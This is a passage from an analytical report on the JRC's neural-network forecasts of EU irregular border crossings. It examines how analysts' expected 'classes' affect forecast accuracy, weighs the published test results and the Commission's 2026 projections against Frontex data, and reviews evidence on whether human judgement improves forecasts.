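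Support for covariates has spread quickly. Google's TimesFM could use only the history of a single series until version 3, which came out in August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, give the example of an ice cream seller who enters next month's planned promotions and gets a forecast with sales about 20% higher on the promotion days. Ashok and colleagues list four more pretrained forecasting models that accept both past and future covariates: Timestral, t0-gamma, TiRex-2 and TS-ICL. Others, such as FlowState and Toto-2.0, accept none, according to *FETS Benchmark* (2026). *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026) describes a workaround for these models, in which a separate regression, usually linear, estimates the covariates' effect and adds it to the model's forecast.

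A model that accepts a covariate may still use it poorly. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, gave two models the series itself as a covariate, including the future values they had to forecast. This is an extreme version of the JRC's outcome-derived class. With 168 hours of electricity data, about as many values as the JRC has months, the covariate cut Chronos-2's squared error for the next 24 hours by three quarters. With 24 hours of history, it cut the error by only a quarter. When the series was a simple combination of three covariates, Chronos-2 gained nothing from them, while TabPFN-TS, a model built for tables of data, became almost perfectly accurate. But TabPFN-TS has trouble outside the range it has seen, and *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that it does not extrapolate even a straight-line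 trend.

Entering the class as a covariate with known future values also matters. In *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), Chronos-2 predicted a random series almost perfectly when a future covariate copied it. The model failed when the same information came from a past-only covariate that led the series. A team could check its setup by running the model with classes of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.2 and everything else unchanged. If the forecasts barely differ, the model is making little use of the class.

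## What happens when the analyst assigns the wrong class

A model that responds strongly to the class will respond just as strongly when the class is wrong. The JRC network is trained only on classes derived from actual outcomes, which are never wrong, so its forecast reflects the full difference between low and high months whenever an analyst expects a high month. Bosco and colleagues simulated analysts' imprecision in testing but not in training.

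Suppose a team has kept the classes that one analyst assigned to 100 past months. The table compares them with what happened.

| Analyst's class | True class 0 | True class 0.5 | True class 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 10 | 4 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

The analyst was right in 64 months and used each class as often as it occurred. Class 1 made up 14% of all months but 43% (six) of the 14 months the analyst assigned to it, so the analyst's classes were clearly informative. Yet a model that treats these classes as always correct will forecast worse than one that ignores the analyst.

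### The break-even point

Take the linear model

y = a + b × c + noise

where y is the number of crossings, c is the true class, and the noise is everything the class doesn't explain. If the team enters the analyst's class g instead of c, the forecast is wrong by b × (c − g) plus the noise. Provided the noise is unrelated to the analyst's mistakes, the mean squared error is

b² × (mean of (g − c)²) + variance of the noise

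A team that ignores the analyst can enter the average class every month. Its mean squared error is

b² × (variance of c) + variance of the noise

The two expressions differ in only one place. Using the analyst's class improves the forecast if the class's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the true class, and worsens it otherwise. The size of b affects only how much the forecast improves or worsens.

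In the 100 months, the analyst missed by one class 28 times, with a squared error of 0.25 each time, and by two classes eight times, with a squared error of 1 each time. These errors add up to 15, or 0.150 per month. The variance of the true class is only 0.132, so the forecasts would be better without the analyst.

Economists face the same decision when they consider using a forecast of, say, interest rates as an input. Ashley proposed a criterion in 1983 for judging whether such variables are forecast well enough to use. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) extends that criterion by adding a ratio-based test, a difference-based test and a Bayesian test.

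It helps to split the analyst's error into parts. Let r be the correlation between the analyst's classes and the true ones, k the standard deviation of the analyst's classes divided by that of the true ones, d the average difference between the two, and s the standard deviation of the true class. Then

skill = r² − (r − k)² − (d ÷ s)²

Skill here is the proportion by which the analyst reduces the squared error that comes from not knowing the class, so at zero skill the analyst neither reduces nor increases that error. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split the skill of weather forecasts into similar terms.

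If the analyst's classes have the right average and the right spread, d is 0 and k is 1, and the formula simplifies to 2r − 1. The analyst therefore helps only if the correlation, r, is above 0.5. In the 100 months it is 0.43, which gives a skill of −13%. With a correlation of zero, the skill is −100%. The squared error then doubles, and the typical error grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, gives the same figure for guesses about the weather compared with a forecast of the climatological average.

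Cautious analysts need a lower correlation. If an analyst's answers vary only half as much as the true classes, k is 0.5 and a correlation above 0.25 is enough.

### How many mistakes an analyst can make

For an exponential distribution, with 63% of months in class 0, 23% in class 0.5 and 14% in class 1, the variance of the class is 0.130. If an analyst's misses are all by one class, their mean squared error is 0.25 times the share of misses, so they do harm when they miss more than 0.130 ÷ 0.25 = 52% of the time. If every miss is by two classes, they do harm when they miss more than 13% of the time.

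The same calculation works for the JRC's routes, using the class shares in the paper's supplement.

| Route | Variance of the class | Limit if all misses are by one class | Limit if all misses are by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 0.130 | 52% | 13% |
| Central Mediterranean | 0.170 | 68% | 17% |
| Western Mediterranean | 0.140 | 56% | 14% |
| West African | 0.106 | 43% | 11% |
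| Western Balkan | 0.104 | 42% | 10% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 0.077 | 31% | 8% |

The limits for one-class misses seem high, but a few larger misses use them up quickly. In the 100 months, the eight two-class misses did more total harm to the forecasts than the 28 one-class misses.

The limits are tightest on routes that are nearly always quiet, because the average class is already close to the truth in most months. On these routes, the share of correct answers is also a poor guide to an analyst's value. An analyst who assigned class 0 to every month on the Eastern Mediterranean route would have been right 89% of the time, but the mean squared error would have been 0.086, slightly worse than the 0.077 from entering the average class.

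### Better base forecasts and biased analysts

So far the analyst has competed only with a constant. A base forecast that uses recent counts can predict part of the class by itself, since a route that is very busy now will probably still be busy next month. If the base forecast explains a share R² of the variance of the class, the analyst's mean squared error has to be below (1 − R²) times that variance. With the right average and spread, the required correlation rises from 0.5 to

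(1 + R²) ÷ 2

Suppose the present class has a correlation of 0.8 with the class three months ago and 0.3 with the class a year ago. For a forecast three months ahead, the base forecast explains 64% of the variance, so the analyst needs a correlation of 0.82. For a forecast a year ahead, the base forecast explains only 9%, so the analyst needs 0.55. The same analyst could easily make the forecast worse in the first few months and better after that, in which case the team should leave the early months to the model.

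The JRC network's forecasts are easier for analysts to improve partly because the network doesn't take recent counts as inputs. An analyst who improves them might add nothing to the forecasts of a model that uses last month's figure.

Constant optimism or pessimism lowers skill by a separate term in the formula, (d ÷ s)². An analyst with a correlation of 0.6 and the right spread has a skill of 20%. If, to be cautious, this analyst places every month 0.2 too high, the term is 0.04 ÷ 0.130, or 31%, and the skill falls to −11%.

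Such a bias is especially harmful in a forecast for a whole year. On the first invented border, where moving from class 0 to class 1 adds 180 crossings a month, a constant error of 0.2 adds 36 crossings to each month and 432 to the year. Random mistakes that change from month to month partly cancel out in the annual total. But a team that sets one class for each half-year gets little of this benefit, because each wrong class applies for six months. Entering 1 instead of 0 for six months adds 1,080 crossings to a forecast that should have been about 1,200.

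### Giving the class less weight

The analyst with the 100-month record has useful information, but the model causes harm by giving it too much weight. Several methods can reduce that weight.

Training on archived analyst-assigned classes does this automatically. In the linear model, the coefficient for this analyst would be 43% of b, because the analyst's classes have the right spread and a correlation of 0.43. Training also corrects a constant bias by adjusting the intercept, a.

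Unlike a team of analysts, a weather service can create a missing archive of forecasts afterwards. *Reforecasts* (Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, 2006) describes a dataset made by running a fixed 1998 version of a US weather model for every day since 1979. Researchers could then use decades of forecasts to diagnose the model's errors.

A short archive gives only a rough idea of an analyst's reliability. After three years of ten entries a year, an estimated correlation of 0.43 would have a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the true value could be 0.15 or 0.7. Showing that the analyst improves the forecast takes even longer. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how long a test period must be for a reduction in squared error to be significant. If two forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors, a standard F-test needs about 220 forecasts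 to detect a 20% reduction at the 5% level. Real forecasts of the same series share many of their errors, which makes a difference easier to detect, but errors that last for months make it harder.

Without a usable archive, the team can shrink the class towards its average before entering it:

class entered = average class + w × (analyst's class − average class)

If an analyst's answers have the right spread, the best weight w is the correlation r. With w = 0.43 and an average class of 0.255, an answer of 1 becomes 0.58, 0.5 becomes 0.36 and 0 becomes 0.14. *Beyond Optimal Forecasting* (2006) proves a related result for models estimated from small samples, whose noisy forecasts have the smallest mean squared error when they are pulled towards zero by the right amount.

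The team has to guess w, but a poor guess adds little error. The next table shows the squared error of forecasts that use the analyst's class, as a percentage of the squared error without the analyst.

| Correlation r | Full weight | Half weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160% | 105% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 120% | 85% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 65% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 45% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 35% | 19% |

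Half weight is almost as good as the best weight for moderately accurate analysts, and it helps whenever the correlation is above 0.25. Full weight is better than half weight only when the correlation is above 0.75. A team that knows nothing about its analysts' accuracy should probably start with half weight.

This advice assumes that analysts pick the class they think most likely, without hedging. An analyst who answers 0.6 because a high month seems only fairly likely has already shrunk the answer, and shrinking it again would waste information.

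Another remedy is to put mistakes into the training data. Using the pattern in the 100 months, the team would keep a true class 1 with probability 6/14 and change it to 0.5 or to 0 with probability 4/14 each. It would treat the other classes in the same way, make many altered copies of the record, and train the network on all of them. The network then learns how much weight to give a class that may be wrong, even where the effect of the class depends on the month. The artificial mistakes should last as long as real ones do. If they changed every month, a model that reads the whole series of classes, such as Chronos-2, could average them out and would again give the class too much weight.

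The last remedy leaves the trained model alone. The team runs it once for each class, as it would if the analyst gave probabilities, but takes the weights from the analyst's record. When this analyst says 1, the probabilities are 4/14, 4/14 and 6/14. With the July averages from the second invented route, the forecast is

(4 × 167 + 4 × 500 + 6 × 1,000) ÷ 14 = 619

The table compares this with the alternatives. The last column shows the typical error from not knowing the class. It excludes the variation within each class, which is the same for every method.

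| Treatment of the analyst's class | Forecast if analyst says 0 | If 0.5 | If 1 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 360 | 360 | 360 | 292 |
| Take it at face value | 167 | 500 | 1,000 | 313 |
| Shrink it, w = 0.43 | 263 | 408 | 578 | 265 |
| Average over the true classes | 272 | 442 | 619 | 264 |

Averaging and shrinking are about equally accurate, but averaging keeps the three separate forecasts, which the team needs to give a realistic range. If the model's range for a high July contains the true count 80% of the time when July is high, and never otherwise, a team that treated the analyst's 1 as certain would give a range that contains the true count only 34% of the time.

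All these remedies also weaken correct warnings. If the analyst assigns class 1 and July has 1,000 crossings, the averaged forecast is 381 too low, while the forecast that takes the class at face value is exactly right. The remedies help over many forecasts, but an analyst's record from ordinary years may be a poor guide to their judgement in the year of a regime shift.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

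Before deciding how much weight to give its analysts' views, a team might want to know whether the analysts have any information the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's can't show this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities and some noise. An algorithm sees one quantity and uses it perfectly. An expert sees both but reports only whether each is positive or negative, with some random error. The expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still convey information about the second quantity that no algorithm could get from the first.

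Their test works as follows:

1. Pair up past cases that have the same values for all the model's inputs, or nearly the same.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, leaving the outcomes where they are.
3. Calculate the expert's total error on the altered record.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the altered record beats the original. Ties count as a half.

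Suppose a model without the class covariate forecasts 400 crossings for each of two Julys. The analyst assigned class 0 in advance to the July that had 250 crossings and class 1 to the July that had 900, so swapping the two classes would make both wrong. If the analyst used only the information the model uses, such swaps would be as likely to improve the analyst's record as to worsen it. The p-value is the share of altered records that are more accurate than the original, which is roughly the chance that an analyst without private information would do this well.

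Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract, where physicians had to decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. Admission was right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge was wrong if the patient had to come back within 30 days.

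By this standard, the physicians weren't very accurate. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had an outcome that justified admission, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the physicians' 99%. The test still found that the physicians had information the score didn't capture.

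| Pairs of patients | Swaps that increased the error | Swaps that reduced it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Most swaps changed nothing, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The swaps that did matter nearly always made the physicians' record worse. In the first four rows, the two patients in every pair had identical values for all nine characteristics, so no algorithm limited to those characteristics could have told them apart. The last row is slightly weaker evidence because it includes 265 pairs that didn't match exactly. The physicians may have used facts such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

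A migration team could run the same test by pairing periods for which its model made similar base forecasts. With an analyst like the one in the 100-month record, about a third of randomly chosen pairs would be informative, and about four fifths of those would favour the analyst. Ten entries a year make five pairs, so collecting ten informative pairs would take about six years. A split of eight to two would give a p-value of 0.03. The team would then find that this analyst has private information, even though taking the analyst's classes at face value makes the forecasts worse.

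### Using experts only where they help

A positive result doesn't show which cases the experts are good at. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, grouping the emergency patients by their nine characteristics produces 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Testing each group separately at the 5% level would give about 33 positive results by chance alone.

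Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid this by forming much larger groups. They start with a family of models that the organisation could realistically use, such as small decision trees, and divide the cases into groups within which no model in the family usefully predicts the outcome. Formally, the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome within each group must be between −α and α, where α is a small number.

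The method regresses outcomes on the expert's predictions separately for each group, which gives each group its own straight line. It forecasts a new case using the line for that case's group. If the expert's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes in a group, the line is flat and the forecast is the group's average. In effect, each group has its own shrinkage weight, which is zero when the predictions and outcomes are unrelated.

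The gain has a guaranteed minimum. If outcomes and expert predictions lie between 0 and 1, then in every group

error of the line + 4 × (covariance of expert and outcome)² ≤ error of any model in the family + 2α

where "error" means mean squared error. With a covariance of 0.1 and a negligible α, the line's mean squared error is at least 0.04 lower than that of the best model. For an outcome that happens half the time, where always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25, that is a substantial improvement.

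For the emergency patients, the method reduced more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics to seven groups, using trees with at most three levels of yes/no tests. The physicians' decisions contained information that no such tree could provide. Eight algorithms and three radiologists were about equally good on average at detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in nearly 30% of the cases, and the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in that group who didn't have one.

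A migration team could group months by its base model's forecast, perhaps with one group for months that look quiet and another for months when counts have started to change. Analysts might deserve little weight in the quiet group and much more in the other. A team that makes ten entries a year would probably have too few entries for more than two groups, even with the five routes combined.

Neither the matched-pair test nor the group method accounts for forecasts that change the outcome. Suppose an analyst warns of a very busy summer, the EU pays for more patrols in response, and July ends with 300 crossings instead of 1,000. The record will show that the analyst missed by two classes, even though the warning was right, and a model trained on that record will give the next warning less weight.

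## The test on European border crossings

The JRC team tested its model on past years, with simulated analysts in place of real ones. The team built every simulated analyst from the actual outcomes, so the test mostly shows how well the model works when its analysts are right. Under these conditions, the forecast range contained the recorded number of crossings about three quarters of the time.

### Three simulated analysts

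Bosco and colleagues set aside the last 43 months of the Frontex record, from February 2021 to August 2024, and divided them into 32 overlapping twelve-month windows, each starting a month after the one before. For each window and route, they trained a model on all the earlier months and compared its predicted range for the year with the recorded total. To save computing time, they tuned settings such as the number of neurons only for the first window, which they think made the later forecasts slightly worse.

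The team calculated the classes for each window from the recorded counts, then used them to simulate three analysts:

- The first knows the exact class of every month.
- The second knows only the average class of each half-year, and gives all six months that value.
- The third rounds each half-year average to 0, 0.5 or 1.

Bosco and colleagues base their main results on the half-year averages, because they expect real analysts to give only an approximate indication. Their supplement includes this example:

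| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact classes | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Half-year averages | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Rounded averages | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging seems to discard a lot, since the second analyst no longer knows that month 10 will be quiet. But the test scores only the total for the year, and the exact classes and the averages both add up to 4.5 over the twelve months. On the first invented border, where the model predicts 100 crossings plus 180 times the class, both analysts would produce the same forecast:

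12 × 100 + 4.5 × 180 = 2,010

The rounded classes add up to only 3, so the forecast drops to 1,740. On a real route, averaging changes the forecast somewhat, because the effect of a class varies by month and the network can fit a curve. Still, the second analyst knows how busy each half-year will be to within a twelfth of a class. The averages are neither too high nor too low overall, although Bosco and colleagues say that averaging introduces "human bias". An analyst who has to choose one of three classes, as in the JRC's procedure, is more like the third analyst.

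### Coverage and error by route

The table shows in how many of the 32 windows the range contained the recorded total, followed by the mean error in crossings.

| Route | Coverage, averages | Coverage, rounded | Coverage, exact | Error, averages | Error, rounded | Error, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 25 | 31 | 89 | 262 | 20 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 23 | 26 | 2,213 | 2,419 | 899 |
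| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 31 | 32 | 189 | 83 | 0 |
| Western Balkan | 19 | 10 | 18 | 4,936 | 11,085 | 7,827 |
| West African | 20 | 19 | 23 | 1,570 | 1,288 | 1,024 |

Over all five routes, coverage was 74% with half-year averages, 68% with rounded averages and 81% with exact classes. The last figure is surprisingly low, because the range runs from the smallest to the largest of 10,000 artificial years and should contain almost every actual value if those years represent the real uncertainty. With exact classes, the actual value fell outside the range in 30 of 160 cases, even though the class was right in every month.

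The paper measures error only from the recorded total to the nearer end of the forecast range, which makes the errors look small, at 0.5% to 4% of the recorded total in the main results. If the range is 1,000 to 3,000 and the recorded total is 3,050, the error is 50, or less than 2%, although the middle of the range is 1,050 too low. If the total is 2,990, the error is zero. The paper also reports that the model explained between 89% and 98% of the variance, and this figure seems to be inflated in the same way. With exact classes on the Eastern Mediterranean route, it reaches 100%, which makes sense only if any total inside the range counts as a perfect prediction.

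A forecaster could reduce such an error to zero by making the range wide enough. The interval score, a standard measure in which lower is better, discourages this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a range meant to contain the true total 80% of the time, the penalty is ten points for each crossing by which the range misses. If the true total is 3,050, a range from 1,000 to 3,000 scores 2,000 + 500 = 2,500, while a range from 2,600 to 3,000 scores 400 + 500 = 900. The JRC's measure rates the two ranges as equally good. The paper shows the widths only in its graphs. To use the interval score, the team would also have to decide how likely its ranges should be to contain the true total.

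The mean also includes a zero for every window in which the range contained the total. On the Western Balkan route, the range based on half-year averages missed the total 13 times, by about 12,000 crossings each time, or roughly 10% of the recorded total. The range based on rounded averages missed it 22 times, by about 16,000 each time. Bosco and colleagues write that the error outside the range "was never significantly large", but errors of this size might matter to a government that had planned for the top of the range.

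### Why exact classes did worse in the Western Balkans

Rounding more than doubled the error on the Western Balkan route but reduced it on the Eastern Mediterranean and West African routes. Some of these differences may be due to chance, particularly where coverage changed by only one window. On the West African route, where forecasts were generally too low, rounding probably helped by moving averages above 0.75 up to 1.

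More surprisingly, the half-year averages beat the exact classes in the Western Balkans, with an error of 4,936 compared with 7,827, even though the exact classes gave the model more accurate information about the future. The likely cause is how the thresholds classify autumn months. For each month from September to December, 14 of the 15 years are in class 0 in the supplement's figures, one is in class 1 and none is in between. The exception is almost certainly 2015, the year of the migration crisis, whose huge counts inflated the standard deviation. Crossings in 2021 and 2022 were the highest since that crisis, but their autumn months still fell in class 0, together with the quietest autumns on record. An analyst who gave the exact class for October 2022 would therefore have told the model to expect a "stable" month.

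Averaging partly corrected this by accident. Suppose the exact classes from July to December are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.17, so the autumn months get a class slightly above zero. Even a small increase can add many crossings to the autumn forecast, because the network's only example of a high autumn is from 2015. Rounding the average sets all six months to 0, including July and August, and the forecast falls below the one from the exact classes. This would explain the order of the three errors, although the paper gives no monthly forecasts to confirm it.

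Bosco and colleagues recognise that basing the classes on historical values made the forecasts for 2021 and 2022 too low. A real analyst who called autumn 2022 very busy might have improved on the forecast made with the exact class, but only by ignoring how the classes were defined.

### What the simulated analysts could not show

Rounding changes a half-year average by at most 0.25, so none of the three analysts is wrong by more than that about how busy a half-year will be. The team concludes that the model is robust to moderate changes in the class, except for the Western Balkans. That seems fair for four routes, but the test does not cover larger mistakes, such as expecting a quiet half-year and getting a record one. The break-even calculation for mistaken analysts suggests that these larger mistakes do most of the harm.

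The 32 windows also overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 32 independent windows would. Adjacent windows share eleven of their twelve months, and one extraordinary month can affect the result in up to twelve windows. The 43 months contain only three separate years. The Central Mediterranean's coverage of 22 windows out of 32, or 69%, would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points if all 32 windows were independent, but about 27 points with three independent years.

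Using five routes helps less than it might, because events on one route affect others. The European Commission says in its first annual report that fewer crossings in the Eastern Mediterranean contributed to the fall in the Western Balkans.

The test was also easier than a real forecast because each test model had data up to the month before its window, whereas Frontex's figures arrive two to three months late. For a projection due in mid-October and covering the next calendar year, the latest available count would be for July or August, so the forecast for December of that year would be 16 or 17 months beyond the latest data. The delay would affect the analysts, though it may matter little for a network that takes no recent counts as inputs.

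Most importantly, the team published no results for the model without the class covariate, or for simple alternatives such as repeating the previous year's total or averaging past months with the same class and calendar month. That average would use the same information about the outcome as the JRC network, so comparing the two would show what the network adds. Without such comparisons, coverage of 74% could mean that the class covariate helps a great deal, or that an ordinary seasonal model with wide ranges would have done as well.

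### The team's case for its method

Bosco and colleagues acknowledge that even forward-looking analysts mostly describe past and present developments, so they could miss a future political crisis or natural disaster just as a purely statistical model would. The routes also differ a lot. In the Western Balkans, crossings more than doubled in 2021 and rose by another 136% in 2022, leaving them at least 4.7 times as high as in 2020. They then fell in 2023, perhaps because of tighter border controls. Record levels on the West African route had led the team to try a class of 1.2. The team attributes the misses in the Central Mediterranean to political changes in Tunisia in early 2023.

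Analysts should be most useful on these three routes, because past data gave little indication of what was coming. With half-year averages, coverage was 64% on these routes, compared with 91% on the Eastern and Western Mediterranean routes. Better political insight would not have raised coverage, since the simulated analysts already knew the classes. The classes were too coarse, or their thresholds too dependent on the past, to describe the new levels.

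Most totals fell inside the range, which supports the method's accuracy. Bosco and colleagues also argue that the class covariate makes the model more robust, although only a run without the covariate could show this. They consider policy analysts' participation essential in the Commission's work and expect it to make the results easier to understand and trust. These benefits could justify the method even if it were no more accurate than a purely statistical one. They also see a gap in the research, citing a review of 107 documents on migration scenarios that found only four that forecast migration with a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods.

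### The 2024 data-driven model

The team first tried to forecast crossings without analysts. *A Machine Learning architecture to forecast Irregular Border Crossings and Asylum requests for policy support in Europe*, which Bosco, Minora and three colleagues published in 2024, describes the earlier model. That model relied on published "drivers" of migration, which the team chose after an extensive review of academic publications and online collections. It also used the simplified SIEVE procedure to select networks.

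According to Bosco and colleagues, the study showed that a purely data-driven approach had potential, but the shortage of good drivers kept it from producing consistently accurate forecasts. They do not compare the two models' errors, and a comparison would be hard to interpret because the new model differs in at least three ways. It forecasts twelve months ahead instead of six, it no longer uses the drivers or recent crossings, and it has the class covariate. Any gain in accuracy might come from the class, or from a small network with few inputs overfitting less. The class in the new model's test was also derived from the outcome itself, an advantage that no driver of migration could have.

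The 2024 model is therefore good evidence that published drivers were a poor basis for these forecasts. It is weaker evidence for using analysts' expectations, since the team could also have dropped the drivers without adding anything in their place.

### A test that would isolate the analysts' contribution

A better test would run the same model in several versions that differ only in the class. Before each year begins, the team would record the analysts' classes and fix the thresholds. After the year ends, it would compare

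1. a model without the class covariate,
2. the model with last year's classes carried forward,
3. the model with the analysts' classes,
4. the model with outcome-derived classes.

The difference between the first and third versions measures what the analysts contribute. The second version represents an analyst who expects no change. If the third is no better than the second, the team could replace the interviews with a rule. The fourth shows how much perfect knowledge of the class would improve the forecast.

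Suppose the record for the first invented border covers 120 months, six of them with high numbers of crossings. The neighbouring country then stops policing its coast, so 3,600 people cross in the next year. The analyst expects crossings to rise but answers only 0.5.

| Version | Class | Forecast for the year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the class covariate | none | 1,308 | 2,292 |
| Last year's class | 0 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
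| Analyst's class | 0.5 | 2,280 | 1,320 |
| Outcome-derived class | 1 | 3,360 | 240 |

The analyst reduced the error by 972 crossings, less than half of the 2,052 possible with the outcome-derived class. The JRC's published results correspond to the last row, or a less precise version of it, and include nothing to compare it with.

The team could run the first two versions on its existing 32 windows now, because neither needs an analyst. This would show whether the class covariate could improve the forecasts, and on which routes. Testing the analysts would take 44 years at one forecast a year for each of five routes, because Ashley's calculation requires 220 forecasts to detect a 20% reduction in squared error. However, the analysts' main purpose is to warn of regime shifts, where a good warning would reduce the error by much more than 20%. A handful of such cases would be informative, provided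 the team also counted false alarms.

### The Commission's yearly projections

The EU regulation on asylum and migration management requires the Commission to make a yearly projection that includes "the number of anticipated arrivals by sea", but does not prescribe a forecasting method.

The Commission adopted its first report on 11 November 2025. The public version describes the expected trend on each route but gives no ranges. The details are in a separate staff document, which the Commission classified as restricted. The second report followed on 6 November 2026, the day the new yearly cycle began (European Commission, *Commission launches second Annual Migration Management Cycle*, 2026). Both reports came about three to four weeks after the legal deadline of 15 October.

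It seems very likely that the European Commission's projection used the model in the JRC paper or a close relative, but official sources don't quite confirm this. In its first report, the Commission writes that the projection "builds on a methodology" from the JRC, which it tested with a network of EU bodies and member states that monitors migration. The report does not name the paper or mention neural networks or classes. Bosco and colleagues say that they developed their model to meet the regulation's requirements, and they last downloaded their data in April 2025, seven months before the report. However, "builds on" leaves room for changes, and nothing public shows which classes the analysts chose or whether officials adjusted the results.

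In both years, the Commission found that Greece, Cyprus, Italy and Spain were under migratory pressure, which makes them eligible for support from other member states. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026), the Commission's proposal for the 2027 support pool is not public either, but the contributions become public once the member states agree on them.

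### Comparing the 2026 projection with the outcome

In the first report, analysts expected crossings in 2026 to be lower than in 2024 on all the main routes. According to Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 29%*, border authorities detected almost 110,000 crossings from January to October 2026. The next table compares the analysts' expectations with Frontex's figures. The Western Balkan figure covers only January to September and comes from *27% drop in irregular border crossings through W. Balkans to the EU* (2026), a summary of Frontex data by the news agency DTT-NET.

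| Route | Expected for 2026, compared with 2024 | Recorded in 2026, compared with the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | Lower | −29% |
| Central Mediterranean | Stable or lower, and still the busiest | −55% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Lower, depending on events in the Middle East | −12% |
| Western Mediterranean | Stable or lower | +21% |
| West African | Stable or lower | −13% |
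| Western Balkan | Lower | −27% |

The two columns have different base years, so they don't match exactly. The overall direction was clearly right, since crossings more than halved over two years, according to The Brussels Times' summary of the Commission's second report. The expectation for the Western Mediterranean was probably wrong. After a 21% rise, crossings there would be at or below their 2024 level only if they had fallen by at least 17% in 2025.

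The report expected the Central Mediterranean to remain the busiest route, a prediction that doesn't depend on a base year. But by the end of October, that route had about 26,600 crossings, compared with 38,200 in the Eastern Mediterranean. To catch up by the end of the year, it would need about 11,600 more crossings than the Eastern Mediterranean over November and December combined, after averaging only 2,660 a month so far.

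The way Frontex divides the routes may be part of the reason. Libya is the main departure point for the Central Mediterranean, but Frontex counts boats from Libya to Crete as part of the Eastern Mediterranean, where they were the largest group. If smugglers send more boats to Crete and fewer to Italy, the Central Mediterranean forecast becomes too high and the Eastern Mediterranean forecast too low, even if the number leaving Libya stays the same. Analysts knew about the marked increase in arrivals on Crete, which the first report noted, but they or the model may have underestimated it. Gaveas (2026) writes in *Κομισιόν*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, that the second report shows arrivals on Crete up by 105%, although crossings into Greece as a whole fell by 23%. The article also mentions a warning that people will keep arriving from Libya in 2027.

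Getting the overall direction right is weak evidence for the method. Crossings had already fallen by 35% in the year to June 2025, so extending the trend would have given the same prediction. Using 2024 as the base year also made the projection easier to get right. If crossings in 2025 were a quarter below their 2024 level, they could rise by almost a third in 2026 and the projection would still be correct. The report's projection for the Central Mediterranean, "stabilise or decline further", would be wrong only if crossings there clearly increased.

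A range would be much more informative, because it could be wrong about the size of a fall as well as its direction. Suppose the restricted document gave 60,000 to 80,000 crossings for the Central Mediterranean. The public projection would count as a success there, even though the range would have missed by tens of thousands. Outsiders cannot check whether the actual range missed, because its minimum and maximum are not public.

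The West African route shows why the size and timing matter. Crossings there were down 13% over the first ten months of 2026, as expected, but in October they were four times as high as a year earlier. A planner in the Canary Islands who relied on the expected direction for the year would have been unprepared for October.

The Commission could let others check its forecasts by publishing each year's ranges and the classes its analysts chose after the year has ended. It says two other staff documents behind the report are sensitive because their detailed data could hamper its operations and those of EU agencies. That reason is weaker for ten half-year classes and five pairs of numbers from a year that is already over.

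## Whether human judgement improves forecasts

The JRC tested its model with simulated analysts, so evidence on real experts has to come from other sources, mostly companies, where researchers can compare thousands of sales forecasts before and after a planner changed them. On average, these changes improve accuracy a little or not at all. But the averages combine planners who had important news with planners who were only tinkering. Some experts are also much more accurate than a model when a shock begins.

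### Judgemental adjustments in four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced a base forecast for each product, which planners could then adjust. In three of the four companies, their adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it.

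An earlier working paper from the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail on what appears to be the same data. Three of the companies made pharmaceuticals, food and household products, and the paper covers their forecasts for the coming month. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly sales. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales for the forecasts that planners changed.

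| | Raised: before | Raised: after | Lowered: before | Lowered: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, median error | 20.2% | 17.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, mean error | 29.1% | 39.6% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, median error | 21.2% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
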